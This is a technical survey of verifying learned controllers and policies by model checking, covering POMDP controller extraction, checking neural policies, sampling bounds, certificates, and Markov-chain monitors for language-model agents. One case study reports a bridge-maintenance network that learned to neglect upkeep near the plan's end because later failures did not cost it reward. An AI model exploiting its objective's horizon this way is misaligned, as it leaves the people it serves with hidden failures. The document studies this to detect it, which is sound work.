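Galesloot and colleagues also tested a version of RFPG that trains on a random environment in each round instead of the worst one. On the network model, which has 140 environments, this worked almost as well. On the power manager, which has 131,000, it gave much worse controllers, and their quality fluctuated strongly during training. With that many environments, random selection rarely produces one that exposes the controller's weaknesses.

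### Earlier controllers from recurrent networks

RFPG's lead author, Maris Galesloot, mentioned neural networks as a possible way to scale up in Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025). By then, researchers had been turning recurrent networks into verified controllers for several years.

Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network to imitate an agent that can see the full state. They designed the controller's memory by hand, took its action probabilities from the network, and model-checked the result. If the controller failed, they identified the states that contributed to the failure and retrained the network on more runs from those states. On a grid with a moving obstacle and about four million states, their controller reached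 the goal safely with probability 0.95. An established solver, PRISM-POMDP, ran out of memory on a version with fewer than 3,000 states.

However, an agent that sees everything has no reason to gather information. In one task, the agent has to check rocks before deciding which to collect. The training runs never included a check, and the resulting controllers did worse than a standard solver's.

The hand-designed memory was another weakness. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) extracted the memory from the network instead. They inserted a bottleneck whose units can output only −1, 0 or 1, so a bottleneck of B units has at most 3ᴮ states, and each one that occurs becomes a memory node. In a maze, this reduced the expected cost from 100.2 with 11 hand-designed nodes to 23.0 with five extracted ones. When a controller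 failed the check, they examined its action probabilities in the critical states. If these were close to uniform, the network needed more training data there. If the controller was nearly certain of its choices, the controller needed more memory.

*Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) combines extracting a controller from a network with training the network on environments where the controller does badly. Its models give an interval for each transition probability. The algorithm, rFSCNet, clusters similar memory states of the network to form the controller's memory nodes. It then computes a guaranteed bound on the controller's worst-case cost and chooses probabilities within the intervals that make the controller do badly. The next round of training uses these probabilities.

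In an aircraft collision avoidance problem, rFSCNet's median worst-case cost was 103, against 116 for a method that optimizes a controller of fixed size by convex programming. Even an agent that sees the full state could not get below 94. The convex method did worse with more memory nodes, possibly because the additional variables led it into worse local optima, while rFSCNet's results hardly changed. But rFSCNet still learned by imitation, and most of its results rely on example policies that assume the agent will see the full state after one more step. Those policies therefore also undervalue gathering information.

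### How Lexpop trains and compresses a network

Hudák and colleagues replaced imitation with reinforcement learning. Lexpop has three stages:

1. Train a recurrent network with PPO, a policy gradient algorithm, on simulated runs of the model.
2. Record about a million steps of the trained network's behaviour and build a finite-state controller that behaves similarly.
3. Combine the controller with the POMDP and compute its exact value with Storm.

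The simulator runs 256 copies of the environment in parallel, for 32 steps each per training iteration. Each iteration therefore uses about 8,200 simulated steps, whether the model has a thousand states or half a million. On one POMDP, 4,000 iterations took about 23 minutes on a laptop processor.

The training reward differs from the original specification. For reachability problems, training gives a reward of 40 for reaching the target and uses a discount factor of 0.995. Hudák and colleagues found that a factor of 0.99 changed which policy was best, while 0.999 made training unstable. The last stage uses the original specification without discounting, so a poor training reward can lead to a worse controller but cannot make the reported value wrong.

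For the second stage, Hudák and colleagues compared two extraction methods. Alergia, an algorithm for learning automata, arranges the recorded runs in a tree that branches where their histories differ, then merges branches if a statistical test finds no difference in how the network behaves afterwards. The merged branches become memory nodes. If the network behaves like a finite-state controller, Alergia finds an equivalent one given enough data. However, the user cannot easily control the size of the extracted controller.

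The other method trains a second network to imitate the first. This network has a bottleneck that assigns a probability to each of k memory nodes and chooses one using the same Gumbel-Softmax method as Ansarifard and colleagues. The user sets k directly, so the number of nodes doesn't grow exponentially as it did in the earlier bottleneck, which had 3ᴮ states. After training, a program runs every combination of node and observation through the network and records the resulting probabilities. The controller can also update its memory at random, which the earlier bottleneck did not allow.

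Lexpop does not train the small bottleneck network with PPO from the start because, in preliminary experiments by Hudák and colleagues, the network explored poorly and learned much more slowly. A large continuous memory seems to help the search even when a few nodes are enough for the final controller.

For hidden-model POMDPs, Lexpop starts with a few random environments. After each round of training, it extracts a controller, uses PAYNT to find the controller's worst environment, and adds that environment to the training set. About 60% of the simulators run the newest environment and the rest run older ones, so that the network doesn't get worse on them.

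### The direct comparison

Each method had one hour per run and ten runs per model. The table gives the worst-case value averaged over the middle half of the runs. Higher values are better.

| Model | States | Environments | RFPG | Lexpop with Alergia | Lexpop with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.2 | 290.2 | 294.7 |
| Obstacles, 8 × 8 grid | 380 | 12,000 | −205.1 | −226.0 | −218.3 |
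| Network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| Avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.2 | −161.0 | −163.2 |
| Drone | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Avoid, large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.4 | −172.8 | −170.5 |
| Moving obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,113.8 | −159.0 | −86.9 |

The number of states seems to matter more than the number of environments. RFPG won on the two models with the fewest states, even though one of them has the most environments. On "avoid", Lexpop was better on average, but RFPG's best run narrowly beat Lexpop's best. On the drone model, where the values are probabilities of success, RFPG's controllers almost never succeeded.

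Hudák and colleagues attribute RFPG's poor results on large models to the amount of computation needed for gradients through the complete state space. On the drone and moving obstacles models, RFPG could not finish its first iteration with the intended controller memory, so they had to reduce its controllers to a single node, which left them with no memory. Lexpop's bottleneck controllers had 10 nodes for the drone and about 5 for the moving obstacles.

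RFPG may also compute gradients more slowly than necessary. It uses the method of Heck and colleagues for derivatives, which solves one linear system per parameter when two in total would be enough. A memoryless controller for the drone, with 432 observations and seven actions, can have up to about 3,000 parameters. If RFPG follows that method exactly, a single gradient can require solving thousands of linear systems with 44,000 unknowns each.

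Solving only two systems per gradient could make a large difference on the drone model, but probably less on the moving obstacles. At the speed Badings and colleagues reached on a chain with 320,000 states, it would allow about 13 updates an hour, not counting the time PAYNT needs to find the worst environment.

Two other features of the experiment favour Lexpop. Hudák and colleagues tuned the training reward and the number of iterations for individual models, and the hour does not include the time spent on tuning. They also left out the power manager, a model with 131,000 environments on which RFPG had its clearest lead over the earlier baselines. But Galesloot co-wrote both papers, so unfamiliarity with RFPG or a bad configuration of it probably doesn't explain the gap.

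RFPG uses exact gradients and a table of probabilities, while Lexpop uses sampled gradients and a network, so comparing them doesn't separate the effects of the two differences. Nobody has yet tested sampled gradients on RFPG's own controllers, which would show how much of Lexpop's advantage comes from sampling and how much from the network. The bottleneck network learns slowly, which suggests that both matter.

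### Networks against a solver that uses the model

Hudák and colleagues also compared Lexpop with SAYNT on single POMDPs, giving each method 30 minutes. The network's own value is estimated from simulation, while the other columns give exact values. Higher values are again better.

| Model | States | SAYNT | Lexpop's network | Controller from Alergia | Controller from bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
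| Maze | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | −36.9 | −48.2 | −51.5 | −48.7 |
| Network, small | 17,000 | −10.5 | −7.4 | −8.1 | −7.7 |
| Network, large | 117,000 | −16.1 | −12.6 | −13.8 | −12.7 |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Lexpop's controllers were better than SAYNT's on the five largest models and about as good on the maze. On the large models, SAYNT mostly kept the memoryless controller it started with, because there were too many beliefs to explore and too many controllers to search.

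On the rocks model, the cost of Lexpop's best controllers was about a third higher than SAYNT's. The network had already done badly before extraction, so the problem lies in training. Hudák and colleagues say that SAYNT benefits here from full knowledge of the model. That knowledge may be especially useful for deciding when to gather information, since a belief shows directly what the agent has yet to find out. A network has to learn by trial and error that checking a rock helps later.

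A controller that beats SAYNT may still be far from optimal. For the small network model, Andriushchenko and colleagues report that no controller can have an expected cost below 4.31. Lexpop reduced the cost from 10.5 to 7.7, but the exact check doesn't show whether the gap between 7.7 and 4.31 is due to a weak controller or a loose bound.

### Sampling for the search, exact computation for the check

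Lexpop uses exact computation to check finished controllers, which requires solving only one linear system per environment. Finding a good policy takes thousands of updates, and solving even two linear systems for each would be too slow on a large model. In the hidden-model version, exact computation also guides the search, because the worst environments PAYNT finds determine what the network trains on next. When Hudák and colleagues used random environments for the drone model instead, training became unstable and the verified controllers were far worse.

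PPO can learn from any simulator, but PAYNT and Storm need the complete model of the environment, and Lexpop generates its simulator from the same model file. The largest model in the experiments has 520,000 states. With a three-node controller, that becomes up to about 1.6 million pairs of states and memory nodes.

The controllers are small only in memory. Each node needs a separate list of action probabilities for each observation, so a three-node controller for the "evade" model, which has 158,000 observations, has about 474,000 lists. The model has 314,000 states, so the agent can infer a lot about its current state from the current observation alone, which may be one reason three nodes are enough.

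The exact value applies to the extracted controller, not to the network, as Carr and colleagues pointed out in 2019. A designer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the controller and accept its lower performance. This loss was usually small on single POMDPs. For the drone, for example, the success probability was 0.58 instead of 0.61.

The loss was greater in the large version of "avoid", and it grew as the network improved. To find the cause, Hudák and colleagues removed the bottleneck from the imitating network so that it could use continuous memory. The imitating network then performed as well as the original on the same environments, so the loss came from limiting the memory to ten nodes rather than from the imitation.

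More nodes would reduce this loss but enlarge the induced Markov chain, so the check would take more computation. For some tasks, no practical number of nodes is enough. An agent that must remember 20 independent yes-or-no facts needs about a million nodes, while a recurrent network can store them in 20 numbers. For such a task, a designer who wants a guarantee would have to verify the network itself.

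## Can a trained network policy be verified directly?

A model checker can verify a policy network without first extracting a controller if the network has no memory and the environment has finitely many states. The induced Markov chain is then finite, however large the network is, because it depends only on the action probabilities the network outputs in each state. If the network has memory or the environment has continuous states, the chain is generally not finite, and analysts have to sample runs or prove a bound in some other way.

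### Querying the network state by state

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, presented a tool that builds the induced chain and passes it to Storm. It needs a trained network and a model of the environment as an MDP, and it works as follows:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Feed the state into the network and read off the chosen action.
3. Look up in the MDP where this action can lead, and add those states and their probabilities to the chain.
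4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new state until no new ones appear.
5. Let Storm compute the probability or expected reward on the finished chain.

COOL-MC never examines the network's weights, so a larger network only makes each query slower. Methods that analyse the network's internals, by contrast, do not scale well to many layers and neurons, as Gross and Spieker (2024) note in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*.

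The chain can be much smaller than the full model, depending on how much of what happens in the environment is random. In a taxi task, the MDP has 8,576 states, but the trained policy can reach only 252 of them. In a 10 × 10 grid with two moving obstacles, the policy can reach a million of the 1.08 million states, but the chain has 29 million transitions instead of 119 million because it leaves out the actions the policy doesn't take. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, Storm could not handle the full model, while COOL-MC built and checked the chain in 56 minutes. On a 12 × 12 grid, COOL-MC spent 110 minutes building a chain with 3 million states and 89 million transitions, then ran out of memory during the check.

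The result holds for the MDP, which may differ from the simulator that trained the network. Gross and colleagues trained one network in a standard simulator of a slippery frozen lake and checked it on a separately written model of the same lake. COOL-MC assumes no formal relation between the simulator and the model, so the designer must ensure that they match.

### Why stochastic policies have larger chains

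The 2022 version of COOL-MC treated a stochastic policy as if it always took its most probable action. Gross and Spieker instead keep every action with nonzero probability, which gives the Markov chain induced by the stochastic policy.

A softmax policy can produce a much larger Markov chain than a deterministic policy. Suppose an agent makes ten left-or-right decisions in a row, and every sequence of decisions leads to a different state. A deterministic policy's chain has 11 states, while a softmax policy's chain has 2,047 because the policy gives both actions a positive probability at every decision.

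Gross and Spieker compared the two approaches on three small games, using networks trained with PPO.

| Game and question | States in full model | States, most probable action | States, all actions | Time, most probable action | Time, all actions | Result, most probable action | Result, all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cross the road | 496 | 123 | 496 | 2.5 s | 11 s | 0.70 | 0.70 |
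| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 15,625 | 625 | 15,625 | 1.5 s | 1,325 s | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | 40,960 | 8,192 | 40,960 | 146 s | 1,313 s | 0 | 1 |

In all three games, the stochastic policy's chain contains every state of the full model, so using the policy to narrow down the states removes none of them. The long times come from building the chain, since Storm's calculation takes negligible time. Without a network, building and checking the full model took at most two seconds. Listing all the states first and then running the network on large batches of them would probably be much faster.

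In Crazy Climber, an agent that always takes its most probable action never collides with a falling object, but one that samples its actions from the network's probabilities is certain to collide eventually. The property being checked has no time limit, and even a small chance of a fatal mistake adds up to certainty if it recurs forever. An agent that makes such a mistake with probability 0.0001 per step has a 1% chance of making it within 100 steps and a 63% chance within 10,000. For stochastic policies, a requirement with a step limit is therefore often more informative.

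A step limit also lets an analyst shrink the chain with a known bound on the error. Suppose the analyst leaves out all actions with a probability below one in a million, and there are at most five of these in any state. In a run of 100 steps, the chance of taking at least one is at most 100 · 5 · 0.000001, or 0.05%, so no probability in the result can be off by more than that.

Another option is to deploy and check the deterministic version of the policy. This can work well when the agent sees the full state, but otherwise the policy may need randomness, as in the two-room problem.

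### What exact checks have found

In the case study *COOL-MC*, named after the tool it uses, Gross (2026) trained a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons to maintain three bridges for 20 years on a limited budget. The policy's Markov chain has 27,856 states and 227,000 transitions, compared with 156,579 states and 51 million transitions in the full MDP. The tool took 51 seconds to compute a 3.55% probability that at least one bridge fails under this policy. The best possible policy has a failure probability of zero. Gross constructed the deterioration rates artificially, so these figures do not describe real bridges.

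Gross also used repeated checks to study how the network makes decisions. In one test, a filter changed the network's input so that the year always appeared to be one of the last four, while time in the model passed as usual. The failure probability rose to 7.5%. This suggests that the network had learned to neglect maintenance near the end of the plan, since failures after year 20 do not reduce its reward. An average reward from ordinary test runs would not have revealed this.

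A second case study, *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), examines a network that chooses drug and fluid doses for intensive care patients. The model has 717 states and comes from about 17,000 patient records. Under the network's policy, patients in the model survive with probability 87.51%, the highest value any policy can reach. This result is less impressive because the network first learned to imitate an optimal policy that Storm had computed, and during further training a filter replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one.

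Removing one input at a time and checking the network again was more useful. It showed that the fluid dose of the previous four hours mattered by far the most. Gross warns that the network may have learned to adjust the last dose by a simple rule instead of responding to the patient's condition, which could fail outside the model.

In both studies, Gross checked deterministic policies, although PPO trains stochastic ones. The results therefore apply only to agents that always take the action to which the network assigns the highest probability.

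### Exact checks on graphics processors

A program can check a requirement with a step limit without solving linear equations. It starts with the initial distribution over states, updates it once per step, and adds up the probability that arrives in the target. *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) runs this calculation on graphics processors with a tool called Tessa.

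In the running example, N professors have to answer a poll. Each is away, answering or done, so the chain has 3ᴺ states. For 12 professors, this is 531,441 states, and a full transition matrix would have 282 billion cells. Tessa avoids building this matrix by storing the current distribution as a 12-dimensional array, with three entries along each dimension, and turning the rules for the individual professors into array operations that update the distribution.

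Li and colleagues tested Tessa on three families of models in which each state has many possible successors. On the largest models that any other tool could solve, Tessa was more than 100 times faster than the next best tool. Part of this advantage comes from hardware, because the other tools ran on an ordinary processor. Their data structures do not suit graphics processors well. When each state has few successors, Storm generally needs less memory than Tessa.

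Tessa does not avoid the growth in the number of states. The graphics card in the tests had 11 GB of memory. At eight bytes per number, the distribution alone takes up 9.3 GB for 19 professors, and each additional professor triples this.

Tessa's programs are also differentiable, so standard machine learning software can compute the exact gradient for all parameters at once by working backwards through the steps. Li and colleagues tried this on the Knuth–Yao die with two coins of unknown bias, and gradient descent found the fair coins in well under 100 updates. They did not test it on a policy network. Their core modelling language would have to be extended first, because each of its rules has fixed probabilities and a network's action probabilities vary from state to state.

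### Counting successful runs

All the exact methods above need memory for every state. Statistical model checking avoids this by simulating independent runs and reporting the share that meet the requirement, with a confidence interval. Its memory use does not grow with the number of states, so it can easily handle models with billions of them (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*). It also works for recurrent networks and continuous states, because the checker only has to run the policy.

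A result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of runs. To estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of missing by more, a program needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. The number of states does not occur in the formula, and neither does the size of the network. The two-room problem and an environment with a trillion states need the same number of runs for the same precision.

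For rare failures, another test takes less computation. If a policy fails with probability p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n is about 3/p, so that many runs without a failure rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence.

| Conclusion, with 95% confidence | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Failure rate known to within 0.05 | 738 |
| Failure rate known to within 0.01 | 18,445 |
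| Failure rate known to within 0.001 | 1.8 million |
| Failure rate below 1%, if no run fails | 299 |
| Failure rate below 0.1%, if no run fails | 2,995 |
| Failure rate below one in a million, if no run fails | 3.0 million |

The last conclusion requires about 3 million runs if the test plan allows no failures, and about 4.7 million if it allows one. If each run takes 50 steps, even 3 million runs require 150 million decisions by the network. This is feasible for a small network in a fast simulator but not for a robot in a laboratory.

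These numbers are consistent with the theorem by Yang and colleagues that no fixed number of samples is enough to learn a near-optimal policy for most temporal requirements, because the formula gives a number of runs and each sample in the theorem is a single step. In their example, an agent that keeps choosing the same action needs 1/p steps on average to reach the goal or the trap, so 18,445 runs take a very large number of steps if p is tiny. D'Argenio and colleagues restrict their method to models in which every run ends with probability 1.

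Testing several policies requires more runs of each. Suppose a designer compares 100 versions of a network from different stages of training and wants all 100 estimates to be correct with 95% confidence. A simple method is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally, which allows each estimate a 0.05% chance of being wrong. This raises the number of runs per version from 18,445 to about 41,500. Alternatively, the designer can choose one version by any method and then test only that version on new runs.

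### Certificates for continuous states

Sampling gives a confidence level rather than a proof. To prove a bound when states are continuous, one can divide the state space into finitely many regions and bound the probabilities of moving between them. Gross and Spieker describe 2022 work by Bacci and Parker that does this for stochastic neural policies. The analysis has to determine what the network can output anywhere in a region, so Bacci and Parker encode the network's weights in an optimization problem, which becomes hard to solve for large networks.

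A certificate avoids dividing the problem into a finite chain. It is a function V that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every other state, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its current value.

Mathematicians call a quantity with the third property a supermartingale. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V at the start, because V cannot rise on average but reaches at least 1 in every run that becomes unsafe.

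For example, suppose a drone is x metres off course. At each step, the network's steering halves the deviation with probability 0.8, and a gust doubles it with probability 0.2. The drone crashes if it is 10 metres or more off course. The function V = x²/100 is a certificate, because its expected value after one step is

0.2 · (2x)²/100 + 0.8 · (x/2)²/100 = x²/100.

A drone that starts 1 metre off course therefore crashes with probability at most 1%. The exact probability is 0.39%. From 2.5 metres, the bound is 6.25%, which equals the exact probability. How tight the bound is depends on the choice of V. The function x/10 is also a certificate, but it gives a weaker bound of 10% from 1 metre.

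For a more complex system, V can itself be a neural network, trained by gradient descent to reduce violations of the three conditions at sampled states. The conditions might still fail between the samples, so training alone doesn't prove that they hold. Checking them on a fine grid can complete the proof, if the check includes a safety margin that covers how much V and the system can change between neighbouring points. With 100 points per dimension, the grid has 10,000 points in two dimensions and a trillion in six.

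Manganaris and colleagues include learned certificates among the methods for ensuring that learned robot controllers are safe. These certificates are of particular interest for synthesis because, in a differentiable system, gradient descent can adjust the policy and V together, so the policy learns to behave in a way that V can certify. As with other gradient searches, failing to find a valid V does not prove that none exists. The third condition requires a model of the environment because it concerns the expected value after the next step.

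### Checking the memory of a recurrent network

A recurrent network's action depends on its hidden state, the list of numbers that stores its memory. The same observation can therefore lead to a safe action after one history and a collision after another. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) examines what share of the possible hidden states leads to a bad action in a given situation.

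The difficulty is that most combinations of numbers never occur as hidden states. Their method, RNN-ProVe, therefore learns which ones do:

1. During training, record which hidden states the network has in each state of the environment.
2. Train a second network, the classifier, to recognize hidden states that can occur in a given environment state.
3. For the situation of interest, draw a large number of random hidden states and keep those that the classifier accepts.
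4. Run the policy on each of them and report the share of bad actions.

The method was tested on agents that had to cross a grid without hitting obstacles. The comparison method uses the same classifier but computes the share of bad hidden states exactly, which is much slower.

| Grid | Memory units | RNN-ProVe | Slower exact analysis | Random hidden states without classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
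| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.4% in 0.03 s | 1.4% in 216 s | 23.9% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.4% in 0.02 s | 13.0% in 1,051 s | 21.2% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | 0.8% in 0.02 s | No result in 45 minutes | 4.9% |

Most of the bad actions in the last column come from hidden states that never occur, which is why the classifier is necessary. RNN-ProVe also handled a task in which pairs of agents with up to 32 memory units had to push a box together.

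However, the reported share measures how much of the space of possible hidden states is bad, not how often the agent is in those states. Suppose the memory is a single number. In 99% of runs, the agent reaches a junction with a value between 0.50 and 0.51 and acts safely. In the other 1%, the value is between 0.60 and 0.69, and the agent crashes. Bad values make up 90% of the possible values, although only 1% of runs crash. The measure is useful for finding situations in which an unusual history could be dangerous, but estimating the crash rate requires ordinary simulated runs.

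The stated error margins may also be too narrow. On the largest grid, the classifier was 98.4% accurate and accepted 12.7% of the random hidden states. If it misjudges 1.6% of all the random hidden states, up to an eighth of those it accepts could be impossible. Marzari and Marchesini give a margin of 2.6 percentage points with 99% confidence, but wrongly accepted states could shift the result by more than that.

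### A verifier's feedback instead of its gradient

A verdict on a finished network can also help to improve it. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, tried this without gradient descent, by having a language model write the weights of a small policy network as text. This is possible because simple rules translate directly into the weights of ReLU units. For a whole number f, such as a taxi's fuel level, the difference

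relu(f − 3) − relu(f − 4)

is 1 if f is at least 4 and 0 if it is less. Two units can therefore test whether the taxi has enough fuel, and a unit in the next layer can combine several tests into a rule.

The language model first reads the MDP's code and the requirement, and writes all the network's weights. Storm then computes the optimal actions for every state, and the language model corrects the network where its actions differ from the optimal ones. Finally, COOL-MC checks the network. If the network violates the requirement, the language model receives the computed probability, the network's actions in up to 200 states and one simulated run, and edits the weights again.

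Gross tested two language models on a frozen lake task with 17 states, a taxi task with 8,560 and a simplified stock market with 14,551. The networks had either one hidden layer of 16 units or two of 32. In all 18 runs, the network reached the best possible probability in the first step, before the language model had received any feedback. The main result therefore shows that language models can write good small policies from a model's code, but not that a verifier's feedback helps them.

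Feedback from the model checker helped in one case. In six further runs, the taxi had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. The language model's first version of one network met this requirement with probability 1. The second step raised the network's agreement with the optimal actions from 37.9% to 98.4% of states, but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. The few remaining mistakes were evidently in states that mattered for the requirement, which the accuracy score does not reflect. After one round of feedback, the language model restored the probability to 1.

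This kind of feedback has an advantage over a gradient. The networks in this study always take the action with the highest score, and a tiny change in a weight almost never changes which action that is, so the derivative of the probability of success is zero almost everywhere. A gradient method would need a stochastic version of the policy. For the taxi network, the gradient would then contain 1,606 derivatives, each giving the effect of a slight change in one weight. The language model can instead change a whole rule at once, such as when to refuel.

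A single repair is weak evidence, however. In five of the six runs with the fuel requirement, the first network already met it, so asking for a new network without giving feedback might have worked just as well. Gross did not test this. The models were also small enough for Storm to find the optimal policy by itself, and the language models may have seen the frozen lake task during training.

Larger networks will be harder to write in this way. Of the language models' 95 answers, 40 had the wrong shape, usually because a matrix had one or two rows too many or too few. The evidence is better for using the verifier to choose training data and gradient descent to set the weights. Carr and colleagues chose data using the states that made a controller fail, and Lexpop uses the worst environments that PAYNT finds.

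## Does any of this apply to language-model agents?

A language model exactly fits the definition of a Markov chain, but the chain has far too many states for any solver. Researchers have therefore built smaller chains by dropping unlikely continuations or grouping similar situations. Model checkers handle these smaller chains easily, and designers can use the chains to predict failures and tune a few settings in the software around the model. The model's weights are harder to tune this way, because a fitted chain records how the agent behaved but doesn't show how its behaviour would change with the weights.

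### The state is the whole text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It reads the text so far, called the context, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token, appends it to the context and repeats. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) points out that this process is a Markov chain if the state is the entire context. The next state depends only on the current one, because the current one contains everything the model reads. Once the context reaches its maximum length, the oldest token is dropped each time a new one is added.

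With a vocabulary of T tokens and a context of at most K tokens, the chain has

T + T² + … + Tᴷ

states. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model with two tokens and a context of three, which gives 14 states, and wrote out its full transition matrix. A vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and a context of 100, about one paragraph, already give 10³⁰⁰ states. For GPT-3, a model from 2020, they put the number of nonzero transition probabilities at about 10⁹⁶³². For an agent, each state must also include the condition of the environment, such as the files on a computer.

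Until the context is full, every step makes the text longer, so no state can occur twice in a run. Up to that point the chain is a tree, so the probability of success is a polynomial in the token probabilities and has a derivative everywhere. The number of branches is the only obstacle to computing this probability exactly.

### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

Most branches have a tiny probability. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, measured this on 153 prompts. For Google's Gemma models, the three likeliest tokens together had more than 90% of the probability on average, while Llama 2 spread its probability more widely. Their tool, LLMChecker, uses this to build a small chain:

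1. Start with a prompt and compute the probabilities of the next token.
2. Keep the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α, but never more than k tokens.
3. Add one state for each text that a kept token produces, and one final state for all the others.
4. Repeat this for every new text up to a fixed length.
5. Give each text a score, for example by counting male and female terms, and let Storm compute the probability of reaching a given score.

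The table shows some of the results for texts of five new tokens. The first three rows use α = 0.8 and k = 15, and the last two use α = 0.9 and k = 5.

| Model | Question | States | Time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Male terms after "The player won because" | 17,000 | 45 minutes | 0.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | Same | 188,000 | 9 hours | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | Same | 255,000 | 13 hours | 3.65% |
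| Gemma-2B | Close match to a novel after its opening words | 1,843 | 1.5 minutes | 6% |
| Gemma-7B | Same | 1,823 | 2.3 minutes | 33% |

These probabilities are exact for the reduced chain but only lower bounds for the model itself. With α = 0.8, each step can send 20% of the remaining probability to the final state for discarded texts, or more if the limit of 15 tokens applies first. After five steps, 67% of the probability may be missing. Mistral's true probability of producing a male term could therefore be anywhere from 3.65% to 70% or more, so a low result doesn't show that a model is free of a fault.

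In one test with two new tokens, the limit k mattered less. Raising it from 9 to 32,000 increased the number of states for Gemma-2B from 499 to 9,637 but raised the result only from 0.4% to 0.5%.

The main limit is the length of the text. If the tool keeps three tokens per step, ten steps give about 89,000 texts and twenty steps about five billion, while an agent may write thousands of tokens per task. For a small tree, a program could also compute the exact gradient with respect to the model's weights, using one backward pass through the network for each text the tree extends. This method could suit a decision that the agent expresses in a few tokens, such as whether to approve a request, but not a long task.

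### Grouping situations by the last action

Another way to shrink the chain is to ignore the wording and record only what kind of action the agent takes, such as searching, editing a file or asking the user. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) does this for twelve public collections of recorded runs. Its automata have one state for each kind of action plus a start state, for a total of 7 to 43. Knowing the last action reduced the uncertainty about the next one, measured as entropy, by 51% to 68%. The remaining uncertainty comes from chance and from everything the label leaves out, such as whether an edit was correct.

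Cho and colleagues built one automaton from the runs of four language models on tau2-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools while talking to a user. The automaton could replay every model's runs without a missing transition. They take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the automaton more than the language model does. In pMC terms, the four models seem to share one graph and could be four instantiations of it. But replaying a run tests only whether each transition is possible. The four models may still take the same transitions with very different probabilities, which determine how often an agent succeeds.

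### Predicting danger from a few facts

In *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), experts choose the states. Suppose a household agent must not leave a stove unattended for too long. The experts pick three yes-or-no predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than allowed. These give at most eight states. A program counts the transitions between states in recorded runs, then adds 1 to the count of every transition the experts consider possible, so that rare transitions don't get probability zero. A model checker then computes the probability of staying safe from each state. If the probability for the current state falls below a threshold during a run, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

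Wang and colleagues tested this in simulated household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They learned each chain from 30 runs.

| Monitor's response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop if below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
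| Stop if below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest monitor cut unsafe runs by 94% and completed tasks by 82%. Stopping runs at random would cut both by the same proportion, so the chain helps tell dangerous runs from safe ones, but most of the reduction in unsafe runs comes from stopping nearly everything. Warnings offer a much better tradeoff, with 65% fewer unsafe runs and 20% fewer completed tasks.

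A second test ran the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. The monitor gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, there were no false alarms, and the warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violations. The longest lead time, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of 0.7, at which the false alarm rate on safe runs was 100%.

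Thirty runs are far fewer than a guarantee requires. Wang and colleagues calculate that they would need 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to 100,000 for the household tasks to estimate the probability of staying safe with 95% confidence and an error of at most 0.1. The household figures are for a stronger guarantee, which covers many properties at once.

The numbers can be large because a small error in a transition probability can have a large effect on the result. Suppose that at each step a car moves to a collision with probability 0.00001, moves to its destination with probability 0.00003, and otherwise stays in its current state. The probability that it eventually crashes is 25%. If an estimate puts the per-step collision probability at 0.00003 instead, the calculated probability of a crash rises to 50%.

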